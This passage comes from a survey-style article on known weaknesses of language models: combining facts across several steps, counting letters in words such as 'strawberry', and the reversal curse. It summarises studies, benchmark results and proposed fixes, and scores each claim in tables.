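Karmim and colleagues also argue that a larger model would not help, because more parameters cannot supply missing training examples. That is plausible for their data about fictional people, but it does not transfer easily to commercial models, because scaling those also means training on more text, which may contain more combinations of facts. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in ordinary text could have the same effect as their added text.

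### The moment of answering

In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to the point when the model produces its answer. They tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on questions about dates, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. To make sure a model knew the facts, they asked for each one in several wordings and counted only questions whose facts it got right every time. Without this check, the measured failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, so part of the usual gap comes from unreliable recall.

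Three of the models recalled 88% to 90% of the single facts. On questions with two dates, Qwen3-8B made no mistakes, Qwen2.5-7B got 12% wrong, and DeepHermes-3 got 47% wrong, which is close to guessing. The models are similar in size but differ in their training. Qwen3-8B had reasoning training, and DeepHermes-3 was trained to imitate written reasoning. Each of these figures comes from 25 questions or fewer. On questions with six or more facts, every model failed at least two thirds of the time.

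When the models wrote out their reasoning, they correctly answered 70% to 75% of the questions they had otherwise failed. The facts were therefore available to the models, which could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traces the problem to the layers where the model looks up the second fact. Shi taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a changed fact, for example that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models combined their original facts about half the time, but combined a changed one with a known fact only about 30% of the time. In those layers, the model's internal state still resembled the old country.

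When Shi replaced that state with the model's own representation of the new country, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one form of the questions rose from between 21% and 28% to about 55%. Shi then changed the training so the model learned the right internal state directly. Accuracy with new facts rose to between 62% and 71%, higher than with the original facts, without written steps or a larger model. This is a preprint by a single author, but it suggests that how a developer teaches a model a fact can limit the model more than its size does.

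The explanation based on exposure in training and the one based on what happens when the model answers can both be true. If a model has never practised starting from a bridge it hasn't written down, writing the bridge down lets it use the second fact the way it learned it.

### Results for newer models

*ImplicitHop* (2026) reports tests on recent versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. The models knew every individual fact, but from memory they correctly answered only between 37% and 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps.

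Much of the difficulty was in recalling the facts. When the prompt supplied them under invented names, along with 16 irrelevant chains, all three models scored at least 94% on chains of up to three steps. At six steps, Kimi fell to 29% and the other two to chance. In a separate test on abstract networks of linked points, the models almost always named a neighbour of the starting point but rarely a point two links away. Twelve other models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, showed the same pattern.

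A much simpler test gives modest evidence that scale helps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used a question of seven short sentences that gave three people's birth years and required one extra step to find the right one. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, only the largest transformers beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, scoring about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that advantage.

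*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models on four-step questions that include a calculation. One asks which party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. The number is how many committees of three can be formed from seven people. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, the number is 35, and the answer is Fine Gael. The models chose from four options, so guessing would score 25%.

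| Model | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |

Some of these errors come from missing knowledge, but the models also failed some questions whose four parts they had all answered correctly. They got about 40% of these questions wrong when answering directly and about 18% wrong when they wrote out steps. These error rates are the compositionality gap. Every question includes a calculation, so Gu and colleagues measure more than recall.

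### Scoring record

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues, 2022: GPT-3 models miss combined questions although they know both facts (narrow) | Questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts | None found | None found | Later models unknown; 85% of one question set is open to shortcuts | Persists, for want of a later rerun |
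| Yang and colleagues, February 2024: the second step does not improve with size in Llama 2 (narrow), perhaps because of a fundamental limitation (strong) | Internal signals, with no pass mark | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not scored |
| Yang and colleagues, November 2024: models rarely combine facts unaided (narrow), and more parameters alone will not change this much (strong) | SOCRATES | GPT-4o with written steps, 92.8%, in the same paper; no lag | None found; best 8.4%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Questions with a year as the bridge; later models unknown | Dissolved with aids |
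| Balesni and colleagues, 2024: four models cannot combine two newly taught facts unaided (narrow) | Invented spouses and birthplaces | Not established; written steps work well | None found; at chance | Facts taught in separate documents | Persists |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick, October 2025: the gap remains in large models and in reasoning models (narrow) | Four two-step tasks | None found; smallest gap 18%, o4-mini | None found; smallest gap 39%, Llama 3 405B | Every model tested | Persists |
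| Karmim and colleagues, June 2026: small models cannot combine facts about people who never appear in combined text (narrow), and size would not help (strong) | Invented biographies | None found | None found; at most 2% | People left out of the combined text | Persists |
| *ImplicitHop*, October 2026: recent models fail at four or more steps from memory (narrow) | Chains of real facts | None found | None found; at most 12% | Four or more steps | Persists |

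## Counting letters

In 2024, chatbots commonly answered that the word "strawberry" contains two r's. A child can find the right answer, three, by pointing at each letter, but a language model receives text in pieces larger than single letters.

### How a word reaches a model

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-4 has about 100,000 entries. The model receives only each token's entry number and uses it to look up an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned for that entry during training. The entry number for "berry" does not show that the token contains two r's.

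*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists the ways GPT-4 splits the word. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives a different split as typical.

| Text | Tokens | r's in each token |
|---|---|---|
| strawberry (GPT-4) | str, aw, berry | 1, 0, 2 |
| STRAWBERRY (GPT-4) | ST, RAW, B, ERRY | 0, 1, 0, 2 |
| strawberry (typical split) | st, raw, berry | 0, 1, 2 |

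A space, bracket or comma before the word can also change how it splits into tokens. The variants Rabe and colleagues list use 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn the spelling of each.

The numbers in every row add up to three. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that, in general, a word's letter count is the sum of its tokens' counts. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could store how many r's each token contains and add them up, so tokenization makes counting indirect but not impossible. But the model has to learn these counts from its training text, and if it learns that "berry" has only one r, it will answer two for "strawberry".

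The model can instead write the word out as S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, which usually puts each letter in its own token. It can then count the letters as separate items, though it still has to recall the spelling.

### From GPT-3's spelling to the strawberry question

In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 five tasks with scrambled words. They pointed out that its tokens averaged about 0.7 of a word, so the model had to work with parts of tokens. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 restored about two thirds of the words that had random punctuation or spaces between their letters, but fewer than 1% of the words written backwards.

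The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" came later. Rabe and colleagues date the first discussion of it to around late 2023, and by December 2024 researchers were using it as a stock example. *State Stream Transformer*, published in January 2025, called the wrong answer of two "infamous".

The first model that answered reliably is harder to date because most of the published evidence is single transcripts. In February 2025, *To Think or Not to Think* printed a correct answer from Marco-o1, a reasoning model. Rabe and colleagues report that by 16 November 2025 the most advanced models answered correctly when asked directly, but they do not say which model was first. One correct transcript is weak evidence of reliability, so November 2025 is the safer date, although some models were probably reliable earlier.

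Four changes could explain the improvement: training on the question itself, written spelling, programs run as tools, and larger models.

### Training on the famous question

Rabe and colleagues also tried variants on 16 November 2025, and ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes. Gemini failed when they added an extra r to "strawberry" and a stray parenthesis. Other failures involved misspelled words and a made-up word. An appendix adds screenshots from 7 January 2026, which the researchers present as evidence that developers explicitly trained recent models on the question.

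Direct training on the famous question would lead a model to answer that wording correctly and fail on close variants. Ordinary web text could have the same effect, because by 2025 many pages discussed the three r's in "strawberry" and a model could learn the answer from them without its developer intending it. Either way, a correct answer to this question had become poor evidence that a model could count letters. Marcus had raised the same worry about his published examples.

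Rabe and colleagues say that failures on the variants were not hard to find, but they show a selection from a few attempts and give no failure rate.

### Spelling the word out

Writing out the letters helps only if the model then counts them correctly. *REL* (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write long reasoning. The model spelled "strawberry" correctly, listed only the r's in the last three letters, checked its work and answered two. The unmodified model in *State Stream Transformer* also spelled the word correctly and answered two. Marco-o1 lost track on its first pass, at one point finding two b's, but started again and reached the correct answer of three.

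Familiarity with a word can also interfere with counting its letters. In a transcript from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a reasoning model found the r's in "strawberry" at positions 3, 8 and 9, then wrote that this must be wrong because it remembered two. It went through the letters several more times before settling on three. *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes a transcript about "strawberrry", with an extra r. The model correctly found four r's, then wrote that the user might have meant the ordinary word. Misspelled variants may have remained difficult because the correct count conflicts with the model's strong expectation of the usual spelling.

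These transcripts come from different models and show what can happen, not how often. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with and without written reasoning on several letter tasks. On giving the length of a word, reasoning raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 98% to 100% and made no difference to Gemma 4 31B, which scored 96% both ways. On recognising palindromes (words that read the same in both directions), reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score from 95% to 89%. Each of these prompts included four examples. Written reasoning therefore does not reliably improve performance on letter tasks in models of this size.

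### Running a program

A program handles text as characters, so a short command that counts the r's in a string returns the right number if the model copies the word correctly. Uzan and Pinter (2026) mention code as a partial remedy in *CharBench*, but their test required an immediate answer, so it does not measure how much code helps.

Chat products can run code or reason at length before they reply. A correct answer from one of them does not show whether the model counted the letters, recalled the answer or used a program.

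### Letter counts in ordinary strings

CharBench, which Uzan and Pinter released in August 2025, is a better test of letter counting than the strawberry question because it covers a great many words. They sampled 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a public collection of text and asked four kinds of question:

- how often a given letter occurs
- how many different letters the string contains
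- the position of a letter's first occurrence
- the position of its last occurrence

The models had to reply with only a number. The seven models averaged 50.3% across the four tasks. The table shows five of the models and the average for all seven.

| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
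| GPT-4o mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Average of all seven | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

Counting one letter, as in the strawberry question, was the easiest task. GPT-4o came within about half a point of the 90% threshold. The effect of model size is unclear, since Mistral 7B beat a Llama model ten times its size, the largest Llama beat both, and the models also differ in training.

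Uzan and Pinter then measured how accuracy at counting a letter correlated with properties of the word. The average correlation was −0.31 with the letter's true number of occurrences, −0.21 with the word's length and only −0.05 with its number of tokens, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a negative value means that accuracy falls as the property rises. By this measure, the number of r's in "strawberry" matters more than the number of tokens. They conclude that token structure is only weakly related to counting errors.

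The link between accuracy and the true count may simply reflect a bias towards small numbers. The models tended to answer too low, and a model with that bias will be right more often when the true count is small. Uzan and Pinter balanced their strings by length but describe no balancing by count. Most letters in a short string occur once, so a model that usually answered "one" would probably score well.

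The analysis also compares only models that use the same kind of tokenizer. It shows that exactly how the tokenizer splits a word matters little for counting, but it can't show how well the models would count if they received letters directly.

### Giving models the letters

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained two families of models from scratch, one on ordinary tokens and one on bytes, the units in which computers store text (in English, one byte is usually one letter). They tested both families on CUTE, a set of spelling and word-editing tasks.

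| Parameters | Token model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 69.9% | 99.2% |
| 700 million | 73.0% | 99.5% |
| 1 billion | 76.4% | 99.6% |
| 3 billion | 80.8% | 99.9% |

Making the token models 15 times larger raised their scores by 11 points, while the smallest byte model beat the largest token model by 18 points. This is good evidence that tokenization causes much of the difficulty with spelling. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Wang and colleagues also changed the training method and the embeddings for the byte models. Byte models also do more computation per parameter, since they take about four times as many steps to process the same text.

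Rabe and colleagues tried a smaller change that keeps the tokenizer. Their spelling bee embeddings average each token's usual embedding with a code for its first 16 bytes, so the model receives the spelling along with the token. They trained pairs of models, one with the change and one without, on the same data in the same order.

In the largest pair of models, at roughly 800 million parameters, the change raised accuracy on letter counts from 12.6% to 27.4%, and on naming the letter at a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither model reversed any of the 100 test words, and both usually repeated the word forwards. When asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered two and the modified model answered three. A model that gets about a quarter of letter counts right can easily get one word right by chance, so the 5,000-question test is better evidence.

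### Word length and text by position

SyntaxBench, published in October 2026, provides the clearest comparison by size. Larni and colleagues tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their character-counting task asks for the total length of a string, whereas CharBench's asks how often one letter occurs. Three models of the Qwen3.5 family, answering without written reasoning after four examples, got these shares right:

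| Model | Accuracy on string length |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.698 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.880 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.958 |

This supports the view that size helps, because the three models share a design. Size may help less with counting a single letter, though. Finding a string's length requires only the length of each token, but counting the r's requires information about which letters each token contains.

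Larni and colleagues attribute many of the errors to tokenization. They compared English words with random strings of the same lengths, which tokenizers split into shorter pieces, averaging about 1.9 characters per token instead of 3.2. When accuracy differed by a statistically significant amount, it was nearly always higher on the random strings. Without reasoning or examples, accuracy at giving the length of English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens.

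The comparison at equal length supports this argument better, because words with more tokens are usually longer, and length alone could explain much of the fall from 97.7% to 46.2%. The smallest Qwen3.5 model did better on English words than on random strings, so shorter tokens do not help every model.

Position tasks are harder than counting, and depend more on token structure, because a model needs the order of the letters as well as their number. To find the last r in "strawberry", counting from 0, it has to add the lengths of "str" and "aw" to get 5, recall that the last r in "berry" is at position 3, and answer 8. A longer token hides more of this order. In CharBench, the length of the token containing the letter was the property most closely related to GPT-4o's errors on position tasks.

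Larni and colleagues made the position task much longer. They gave the model a document of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and asked for the text between them. GPT-OSS-20B had the best score with four examples, 6.75%, and got 7.4% with none. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B both scored 0.5%, so tripling the size made no difference. The English documents averaged 2,128 characters, and the model had to keep a running total across hundreds of tokens of unequal length. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary program calls for such work. They did not test frontier models, so their result is little evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

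### What small models encode about letters

A model may encode the right count internally and still give the wrong answer. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues looked for this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026), using Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They asked 10,000 letter-counting questions, split equally among words in which the letter occurs once, twice or three times. Most models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models usually answered "one" regardless of the word.

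The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal state. At the end of the word, the probe predicted the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, including for words it had not seen. It was less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The last layers then shifted probability away from the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer made the habitual answer "one" about 30% more likely.

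Datta and colleagues conclude that these models compute the right count and then override it. They add that scale does not fix this, because the pattern was the same in their larger models and in instruction-trained versions. But their largest model had only 9 billion parameters, which is limited evidence for a claim about scale.

The probe result also needs a control. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, November 2026) tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that a probe can score well without reading a count. A letter that occurs three times usually occurs in a long word, so word length alone predicts part of the answer. In the first version of the task, the probe beat predictors that used only such surface features in 2 of the 16 models, and it did so in 14 after Acharya and colleagues matched the words for length and repeated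 letters. Datta and colleagues describe no such matching, so some of their 80% may come from these surface features.

On the redesigned task, the probe was still about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers at every size, which supports part of the April finding. Acharya and colleagues warn against treating that gap as unused ability, because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled examples and the models saw three. Some other properties did vary with size. For example, when the question asked for a word's last letter, larger models had more information about that letter at the point of answering.

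### Frontier models in 2026

None of these studies measures letter counts in the frontier models of 2026. The closest result is in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which asked models to count repeated symbols in a list. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gave the exact count at almost every length up to 317, then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Wrong answers in the study tended to be round numbers.

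How high a model could count depended heavily on the format. One frontier model could count up to 89 copies of the letter a when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when section signs did. A model that counts in the abstract would not be so sensitive to the separator.

Ordinary words have far fewer than 317 letters, so if Claude Fable 5 spells one out correctly, it can probably count the letters. Any remaining errors would come from misspelling the word or from answering without spelling it out. This doesn't extend to finding text by position in a 2,000-character document, which requires a much longer count.

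### Scoring record: the strawberry question

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public discussion, about late 2023: chatbots find two r's in "strawberry" (narrow) | One question | Marco-o1 with written spelling, one transcript, February 2025; leading chatbots by November 2025; lag at most about two years | Not established | Misspelled and made-up words, November 2025 | Partly dissolved |

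### Scoring record: letter counts in arbitrary words

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzan and Pinter, August 2025: seven models average 77.3% on letter counts (narrow) | CharBench, counting one letter | None found | None found; best 89.5%, GPT-4o | Letters that occur several times; later models unknown | Persists, for want of a later rerun |
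| Datta and colleagues, April 2026: models of 2 to 9 billion parameters are near chance (narrow), and scale does not help (strong) | 10,000 questions with counts of one to three | None found | None found | Every model tested; larger models unknown | Persists |
| Larni and colleagues, October 2026: a 2-billion-parameter model gets 69.8% on string length (narrow) | SyntaxBench, total characters | Not needed | Qwen3.5-27B, 95.8%, in the same paper; no lag | English words of many tokens | Dissolved by scale |

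### Scoring record: position tasks

| Claim and date | Test | First clear with aids | First clear unaided | What still fails | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzan and Pinter, August 2025: models average 43.6% and 32.4% on finding a letter's first and last position (narrow) | CharBench, position tasks | None found | None found; best 64.7% and 63.1%, GPT-4o | Letters inside long tokens; later models unknown | Persists, for want of a later rerun |
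| Larni and colleagues, October 2026: open models of up to 32 billion parameters cannot extract text by position (narrow) | SyntaxBench, 200 to 500 words | None found; best 7.4%, GPT-OSS-20B | None found; best 0.5% | Every model tested; frontier models unknown | Persists |

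## Reversing a learned relation: the reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, September 2023) showed that language models often cannot do this. After training on sentences of the form "A is B", a model could answer questions that started from A, but did no better than guessing on questions that started from B. Because of this weakness, Balesni and colleagues kept their invented facts in logical order when they tested whether models could combine them.

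### Invented people

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 write names and descriptions for fictional celebrities, so that no model could have already read about them. In one group of sentences the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another the description came first, as in a sentence identifying the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* as Uriah Hawthorne. Each group had 30 facts, each written in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences, then asked about the facts in both orders, using new wordings.

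| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because only an exact match counted, and a model can match a name more easily than a whole description.

To test whether a model had learned anything about the reverse direction even when it didn't produce the exact answer, the researchers compared the probability it gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random name from the same set. They found no statistically significant difference in any of three training runs for each of four sizes of GPT-3. The correct name was slightly less likely than the random one in 11 of the 12 runs, but all the runs used the same names, so this pattern is weak evidence of a real difference.

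The four models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and the largest did no better than the smallest. All four trained on the same new sentences, so this test isolates the effect of size better than most comparisons between commercial models, though only up to the size of GPT-3.

Several attempts to help the models also failed. The training set included a third group of facts stated in both orders, which might have taught the models that people often restate facts in reverse. The researchers also tried a larger set of 40,000 sentences and repeated the experiment with Llama 1. In another experiment, they trained Llama 1 models on instructions that matched questions with answers. Accuracy was above 80% when the instruction gave the question first and below 7% when it gave the answer first.

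The models did far better when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3 reversed such facts 100% of the time at every size except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one of the two directions. Each prompt included three solved examples. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT-2 still fails a father-and-son version of this task, while Mistral-7B, a much later model, comes close to solving it. The reversal curse therefore concerns facts stored in a model's parameters, not the model's ability to reverse a sentence it can read.

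### Celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues also tested for the effect with facts about real people. They asked GPT-4 to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb. It answered 79% of these questions correctly, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When given each parent's name and asked for a child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. For example, GPT-4 named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Tom Cruise as her son.

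The 79% covers all the parents, while the 33% covers only the pairs that GPT-4 had already got right from child to parent. This excludes any pair that GPT-4 knew only from parent to child, which exaggerates the gap to some extent.

The researchers called this evidence tentative because they did not know what GPT-4's training text contained. They suspected that it names the celebrity before the parent far more often than the parent before the celebrity. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Llama 1 models had no such training, but they were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

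### Why training leaves the reverse direction unchanged

Training on "A is B" makes a model more likely to produce B after A. Berglund and colleagues suggested that this changes how the model represents A, so that A leads to B, but need not make B lead to A. They also cited Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training examples affected the answers of models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that examples in the same order as the question had far more influence than those in the reverse order.

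Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, prove a version of this for a very simple one-layer model. The model has a weight Y(output, input) for each pair of tokens, which measures how strongly the input token supports the output token. Training on the two-token text "A B" changes the weights as follows, where η is the size of the training step and C is any token other than B:

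change in Y(B, A) = η × (1 − probability of B after A)

change in Y(C, A) = −η × probability of C after A

change in Y(any token, B) = 0

Predicting A after B depends only on the weights in the last line, so training never affects it. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, all weights start at zero, and η is 1. The formulas then give these probabilities:

| Training steps | Probability of B after A | Probability of A after B |
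|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 25% |
| 2 | 65% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |

With enough steps, the first probability approaches 100% and the second stays at 25%. Large models have many layers and use the same parameters for many facts, so an update could in principle also affect the reverse direction. The proof doesn't exclude this, but Berglund and colleagues looked for such an effect in GPT-3 and did not find one.

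### Word order or missing understanding

A model might also fail because it has not learned that "son" is the inverse of "father". In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (January 2026), Zhu, Liu and colleagues distinguished this explanation from one based on word order. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families the text stated a relation both ways, so the models could learn how "father" and "son" relate. For others it gave only one sentence, such as "Omar is the father of Ben", and they asked the models about that sentence in two ways.

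| Question | Answer | Requires the inverse relation | Follows the trained word order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the son of Omar? | Ben | Yes | Yes | Above 95% in the best settings |
| Who is the father of Ben? | Omar | No | No | Far lower |

The models could use the inverse relation when the order matched their training, but failed when the order was reversed, even when they didn't need the inverse. Accuracy fell in the same way for symmetric relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse word. The models did almost equally well in either direction on facts about people's jobs, which appeared in the training text in both orders.

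Zhu and colleagues concluded that word order causes the failures. Their design supports this well, although they tested small models on text built from templates, and most results come from a single run. They also trained the smallest GPT-2 further on the same kind of text. When the fact was in the prompt, its accuracy at completing father-and-son inversions rose from 6% to 99% after 50,000 training samples. Models can therefore learn inverse relations from enough examples. They did not test whether this training also let the model reverse facts stored in its parameters.

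### Which reversals are valid

One objection to the reversal curse is that many sentences of the form "A is B" can't be reversed. "Fido is a dog" does not imply that any given dog is Fido, so a model that learned to reverse every sentence would make mistakes.

Jeon and colleagues define reversal in terms of relations. If the training text states that A has relation R to B, the valid reversal is that B has the inverse relation, written R⁻¹, to A. For example, the reversal of "Omar is the father of Ben" is "Ben is the child of Omar". If the original fact does not support the reversed question, the test may measure what they call over-reversal, in which a model swaps the two sides when it should not.

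The objection is correct about the slogan "A is B", but it only slightly weakens the original experiments. Each invented description was meant to fit exactly one person, so the reversed question had one right answer. A parent can have several children, so Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question about a parent's child ten times, in case it named a sibling first.

### Changing the training text

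The most direct remedy is to train on both directions. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards, with chosen parts such as names left intact. For example, "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies" would also appear as "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne", so the model has to predict the composer from the composition.

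The method doubles the number of training tokens. Golovneva and colleagues report that models trained this way did better than ordinary models on standard tests when both used the same original text, and far better on reversal tests when both used the same amount of computation. They argue that more ordinary text, even the whole internet, would not be enough, because most names are rare and many facts about them will appear in only one order.

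Rewriting facts in both orders also works, as the job facts in Zhu and colleagues' experiment show, but each fact must appear in the text in both orders. In the 2023 experiment, 30 paraphrases in one order did not help, and neither did seeing other facts in both orders. A developer would therefore have to find and rewrite every fact worth reversing.

Changing what a model is trained to predict can reduce the reversal curse without rewriting the training text. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, whose training includes filling in blanks. For invented celebrities whose names came first in the training text, GLM correctly answered about 80% of the reversed questions, while Llama answered none correctly. A fine-tuning method called BICO raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

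### The identity bridge

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, a February 2026 paper, argue that such changes to training can harm a model's other abilities. Their alternative is to add sentences that contain no new information. They invented 100 married couples and fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on three kinds of statement:

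- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then correctly answered about 50% of questions like "Who is Bob's wife?", which never appeared in training, compared with roughly zero after training only on sentences like "The husband of Alice is Bob". A similar test with parents and children gave about the same result.

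The second statement seems to be much of the reason the model learns the reverse direction. It teaches the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, and the question refers to Bob without naming him. When the researchers replaced it with "The name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned the reverse direction. Instead, it often repeated the name in the question and answered that Bob's wife is Bob.

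Accuracy also depended on the names. It was close to 100% when each person's name was a one-token number, about 50% for ordinary two-token names, and 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. A training setting called weight decay, which keeps parameters small, changed the result from 12% to 55%. These results are good evidence that a left-to-right model can learn a reversal it has not seen, but developers could not yet rely on the method.

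### Models that do not write from left to right

Masked diffusion models learn to restore randomly hidden words using the text on both sides. They write an answer by filling in hidden positions over several rounds, and need not go from left to right. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two such models and several ordinary ones on facts stated in one order, then asked about the facts in both orders. The T-REx facts in the table link an entity to a description.

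| Model | Type | Parent and child, trained order | Parent and child, reversed | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 76.7% | 48.3% | 92.3% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 62.0% | 50.0% | 83.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | Left to right | 99.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Random hiding does not fully explain why the diffusion models do better. If the training sentence is "A is B" and A is hidden, the model learns to predict A from a B on its right, but in the reversed question B is on the left. Jeon and colleagues argue that the model stores the link from B to A in a form that does not depend on position, so it works in both cases.

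One test of this explanation used one-layer models and changed only how they represent position. Accuracy on the reversed relation was 11.5% when position formed part of each token's stored content. It was 43.1% with RoPE and 99.8% with ALiBi, which use position only to decide which tokens to attend to. These results support the explanation, at least for one-layer models.

The two diffusion models still got about half of the reversed parent-and-child questions wrong, and they were less accurate than the Qwen models on the same facts in the trained order. Using them would also mean replacing the existing model rather than repairing it.

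### One fact or two entries

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, April 2026) examined what models learn when training appears to fix the reversal curse. It used two methods based on hidden words. In one, BERT-Large, a model that reads in both directions, filled in the hidden words. In the other, Gemma 3 4B, a left-to-right model from Google, had to write out the complete sentence from a version with words hidden.

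On the invented celebrities, BERT-Large correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed questions and Gemma 45.0%, while ordinary training gave almost no correct answers. When the researchers changed the training so that it never hid A, the item the reversed question asks for, accuracy fell to 0% in all three datasets where they could make this change. The fix had worked only because the model had practised predicting A from B, which is the reverse direction.

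Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal state when it answered a question with its state when it answered the reversed one, and found the two far apart. A simple classifier could not reliably tell whether the step from one state to another led from a fact to its reverse or to some other fact. For Gemma, this was true even when the other fact was unrelated. They concluded that the models store the two directions as separate entries, but acknowledge that their classifier could detect only a linear relationship, so the entries may be linked in a more complicated way.

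This is compatible with the results on diffusion models. The link from B to A that Jeon and colleagues describe works wherever B appears in the sentence, but it is different from the link from A to B. Training with hidden words teaches both links.

### What would count as a real fix

A full fix would let a model learn a fact in one order and answer valid reversed questions about it, without a second training example for that fact. It would have to work for new wordings and ordinary names, avoid invalid reversals, and not make the model worse at other tasks. Training on reversed text requires that second example, and the identity bridge needs its own extra sentences and struggles with longer names. Masked diffusion models come closest, but their accuracy is too low.

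Coda-Forno and colleagues want training methods that tie the two directions together, beyond producing correct answers, because a model with two separate entries can hold one and lack the other. One test would be to correct a fact in one direction and see whether the answer in the other direction also changes. Berglund and colleagues cite a method for editing stored facts, by Kevin Meng and colleagues, whose changes did not carry over to the other direction. A model that failed this test could still be useful if its training always created both entries, so requiring only correct answers seems more sensible for most purposes.

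Learning to reverse relations would do more than help a model recall simple facts it could look up, such as the names of celebrities' parents. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) argues that a model needs reversal to connect separate facts in its memory and draw conclusions over several steps.

### Newer models and the celebrity questions

No published study has rerun the 1,573 celebrity pairs on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (February 2026) still illustrates the curse with GPT-4's answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. That question is now a poor test because the 2023 paper and the discussion of it put her name before her son's in many places. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, a page from an online course, says that newer models probably answer it correctly and suggests that this is because of the date of their training data,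 but gives no figures.

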